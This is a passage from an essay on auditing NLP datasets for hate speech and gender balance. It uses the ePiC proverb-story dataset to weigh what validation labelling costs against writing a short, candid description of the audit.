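Ghosh and Srivastava paid 50 cents for each story and 25 cents for marking which parts of a story and its proverb correspond. If each hate speech label had also cost 25 cents, three readings of every story would have cost $1,875 before platform fees, as much as the stories and one set of markings together.

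Ghosh and Srivastava already had crowd workers rate 250 random stories for fluency and creativity, and could have also asked them about hateful content. If the raters had found none and hadn't missed any, the dataset could plausibly contain at most 28 hateful stories. Reading every story would give a stronger result, but the extra question would have cost almost nothing.

The number of passages to label hardly depends on the size of a web corpus, so the same 7,700 would be enough for a corpus of a million passages or a billion. Labelling time does grow with the number of separate estimates, so an auditor who wants this precision for each of ten languages needs about 2,570 hours, even with short passages. Sampling by classifier score can reduce this if the classifier is good. Labelling whole pages in one language would take one person about a working year, which is too much for most students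 but not for a company that trains large language models.

### Would this deter small teams?

A dataset maker with little money or time might reasonably decide that publishing no audit is safer than publishing an incomplete one. *ePiC*'s audit was voluntary and takes up a few sentences and a short appendix. If reviewers had demanded everything in the table, Ghosh and Srivastava might have left the audit out, and readers would know less about the dataset.

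EU lawmakers partly accepted this argument. The amended AI Act lets smaller companies use a simplified form for the technical documentation of high-risk systems.

Longer forms may also add text without adding information. Hugging Face already suggests that dataset cards include a section on biases, but most people leave it out. People who mention the AI Act in their cards tend to state who is responsible for compliance, not how anyone achieved it. They could easily fill a compulsory validation field with similar boilerplate.

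These are good reasons not to require a validation sample from everyone, but much weaker reasons to leave out the other items. Eight of the eleven items, from the construct to the baseline, involve no labelling. Recording them while running the tool takes perhaps half an hour, but someone else may be unable to reconstruct them years later.

A small team can also audit fewer things. Practitioners told Harvey and colleagues that they often give low priority to measuring a harm if they can't think of a way to reduce it. One said, "You only have so many hours in a week". Dataset audits can likewise give low priority to measurements that users couldn't act on. If ePiC's gender count is right, users can report a model's accuracy separately for stories about men and women. It's harder to see what they would do differently if the mean Flesch score were 75 instead of 66.5. The team's time would be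 better spent checking the gender count.

### A short description or a full measurement?

A team that can't afford validation can still describe its audit candidly. For ePiC, this might have read:

> Crowd workers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom invented these stories. Software labelled 61% of the gendered mentions as male, but we haven't checked its labels for errors. A classifier trained on tweets found no hate speech, though it could miss cruelty that contains no slurs. The Flesch scores reflect only the length of words and sentences, so they don't measure the much harder task of understanding what a story has to do with its proverb.

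This would be more useful to most readers than the original wording, because they would know how far to trust each result. But it supports fewer claims than a full measurement would:

| Claim | Short, candid description | Full measurement |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier flagged no stories. | Yes | Yes |
| Men probably appear more often than women. | Yes | Yes, with an estimate of how much more often |
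| Fewer than 1% of the stories are hateful. | No | Yes, if the sample is large enough |
| The dataset is less toxic than another one. | No | Only if somebody has measured the other one by the same definition |
| The dataset contains no hate speech. | No | Only if people have read every story |

How much an auditor should measure depends on what they want to claim. A researcher who wants to warn users that a proverb test has more male characters than female ones can simply describe the audit candidly, but a company that advertises its training data as less toxic than a competitor's needs validation samples from both datasets.
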